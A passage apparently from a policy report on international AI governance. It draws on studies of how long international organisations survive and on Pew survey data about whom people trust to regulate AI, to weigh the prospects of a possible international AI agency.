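Governments founded 561 international organisations between 1815 and 2005, counting those with at least three member states and a permanent office. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. Those that ended had lasted 23 years on average. Almost half of them passed on their work, 61 to a successor and 40 by merging with or joining another organisation. Another 48 ended through inactivity.

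Wars and other upheavals ended many international organisations. At least a quarter of existing organisations closed in the 1930s, and again in the 1940s. *What Kills International Organizations?* similarly finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of closure. Global organisations survived better than regional ones, and technical and scientific ones better than most. Security organisations were the most likely to disappear without a successor. An AI agency would do both technical and security work, so its chances of survival might depend on which it mainly did.

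Organisations with many members also tended to last longer, but treaties negotiated by small groups tended to achieve more. A large AI agency might therefore survive for decades without having much effect. Large membership may not be what makes organisations last, though, because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them.

Some organisations survive in name only. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as she predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. An organisation that met but whose members traded less than predicted was a "zombie", and one that a standard yearbook omitted or listed as inactive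 was dead. Across all the years, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

These figures don't contradict the 39 per cent above, because Gray counted organisations year by year. An organisation that worked for 18 years and then did nothing for two would count as alive for most of those years. Her test can also miss useful work. The Economic Community of West African States did little to liberalise trade, but it developed what was widely regarded as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

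Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay alive if their staff could act independently of governments and if they were based in a city where people wanted to live. She used the city's appeal as a rough measure of staff quality, and judged that appeal by the hardship pay American diplomats received there. For example, the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, based in Georgetown, Guyana, once attracted excellent staff but had trouble filling senior posts after crime and poverty made the city less attractive.

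The finding about staff could matter even more for an AI agency, which would have to compete with companies that may pay an engineer $1 million a year. Being based in a pleasant city would do little to make up for that. The finding about independence is harder to act on, because Barnett and Finnemore feared that independent staff would drift from their mission. Gray's results suggest that tight control to prevent this could leave the agency with little to do except hold meetings.

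An AI agency would also have to survive the departure of members. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by Borzyskowski and Vabulas, found that an organisation is more likely to die as more members leave. However, when the dominant country in a region leaves, the shock can lead to reform and make the organisation more resilient. The World Health Organization has so far survived the American departure, but an AI agency would depend much more on American membership.

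### When two countries matter most

These studies mostly describe average effects across many countries, which can hide the result that matters for AI. If a treaty led 30 countries without a frontier developer to adopt strict testing, but not the United States or China, the treaty might look like a success in a statistical study even though frontier models would be no safer. A treaty that changed only those two countries could appear to have almost no effect.

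The record on survival is more encouraging. Wasil thought an AI agreement might need to last 10 or 50 years. Only 47 of the 561 organisations, about 8 per cent, ended within their first ten years. But an organisation can exist for ten years without doing its job, as the ones Gray calls zombies show. An AI agency would also have to keep up with models whose abilities change within months, and none of these studies tests whether an organisation can do that.

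### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The best recent figures on public trust come from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries. Interviewers questioned 28,333 adults in 24 of them between January and April 2025. The American figures come from two surveys that spring, of 3,605 and 5,023 adults, according to IT-Online. People said how much they trusted the EU, China, the United States and their own country to regulate AI effectively. The table counts "a lot" and "some" as trust, and "not too much" and "none" as distrust. Each figure is the median across countries.

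| Regulator | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The share of people who trusted their own government ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece. In countries outside the EU, a median of 48 per cent trusted the EU, well above the overall figure for trust in the United States. The public abroad might therefore accept European standards more readily than American ones.

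In 2024, a median of 58 per cent of people across 35 countries told Pew they had a favourable view of the UN, and 31 per cent had an unfavourable one. But Pew did not ask about the UN as a regulator of AI, and people can like the UN for its work with refugees without wanting it to inspect computers. Polls about professional bodies have a similar weakness. Most British adults in the BCS survey wanted people in high-impact AI roles to be registered, but supporting registration is different from trusting a particular body to run it.

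Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reports that in all 50 American states, people worried more that AI regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. This suggests that the White House's resistance to regulation is unpopular, but Americans who want stricter rules may still want their own government to write them.

### Being trusted and deserving it

Public trust is a poor measure of whether an institution is competent or honest. The British doctor Harold Shipman murdered some of the patients who trusted him. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency correctly reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, but the American government did not believe it.

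The survey answers also seem to depend a good deal on people's overall opinion of a government. The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* reports that people who liked the EU were consistently more confident that it could regulate AI, and that the same was true of the United States and China. Among Americans, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. They were surveyed a few months after President Trump returned to office, so party loyalty probably explains much of the gap.

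Few people could have based their answers on experience. The interviews outside the United States ended in April 2025, before the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect. The American government first forced a frontier model offline in 2026.

Engineers are more likely to report a dangerous model to an agency they trust, and parliaments are more likely to fund one they trust. Without that support, even an institution that deserves trust may fail. If people trust an institution that does not deserve it, they may stop checking a dangerous system for themselves. Published test results and a record of admitting mistakes would help people judge whether an institution deserves their trust.

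Trust in national governments may also favour plans like the one by Trager and colleagues, in which each government regulates its own companies and an international organisation checks the government. A national regulator would start with much more public confidence in India than in Greece, where people might prefer a European one. China was not among the 25 countries Pew surveyed, so the results do not show what people there would prefer.
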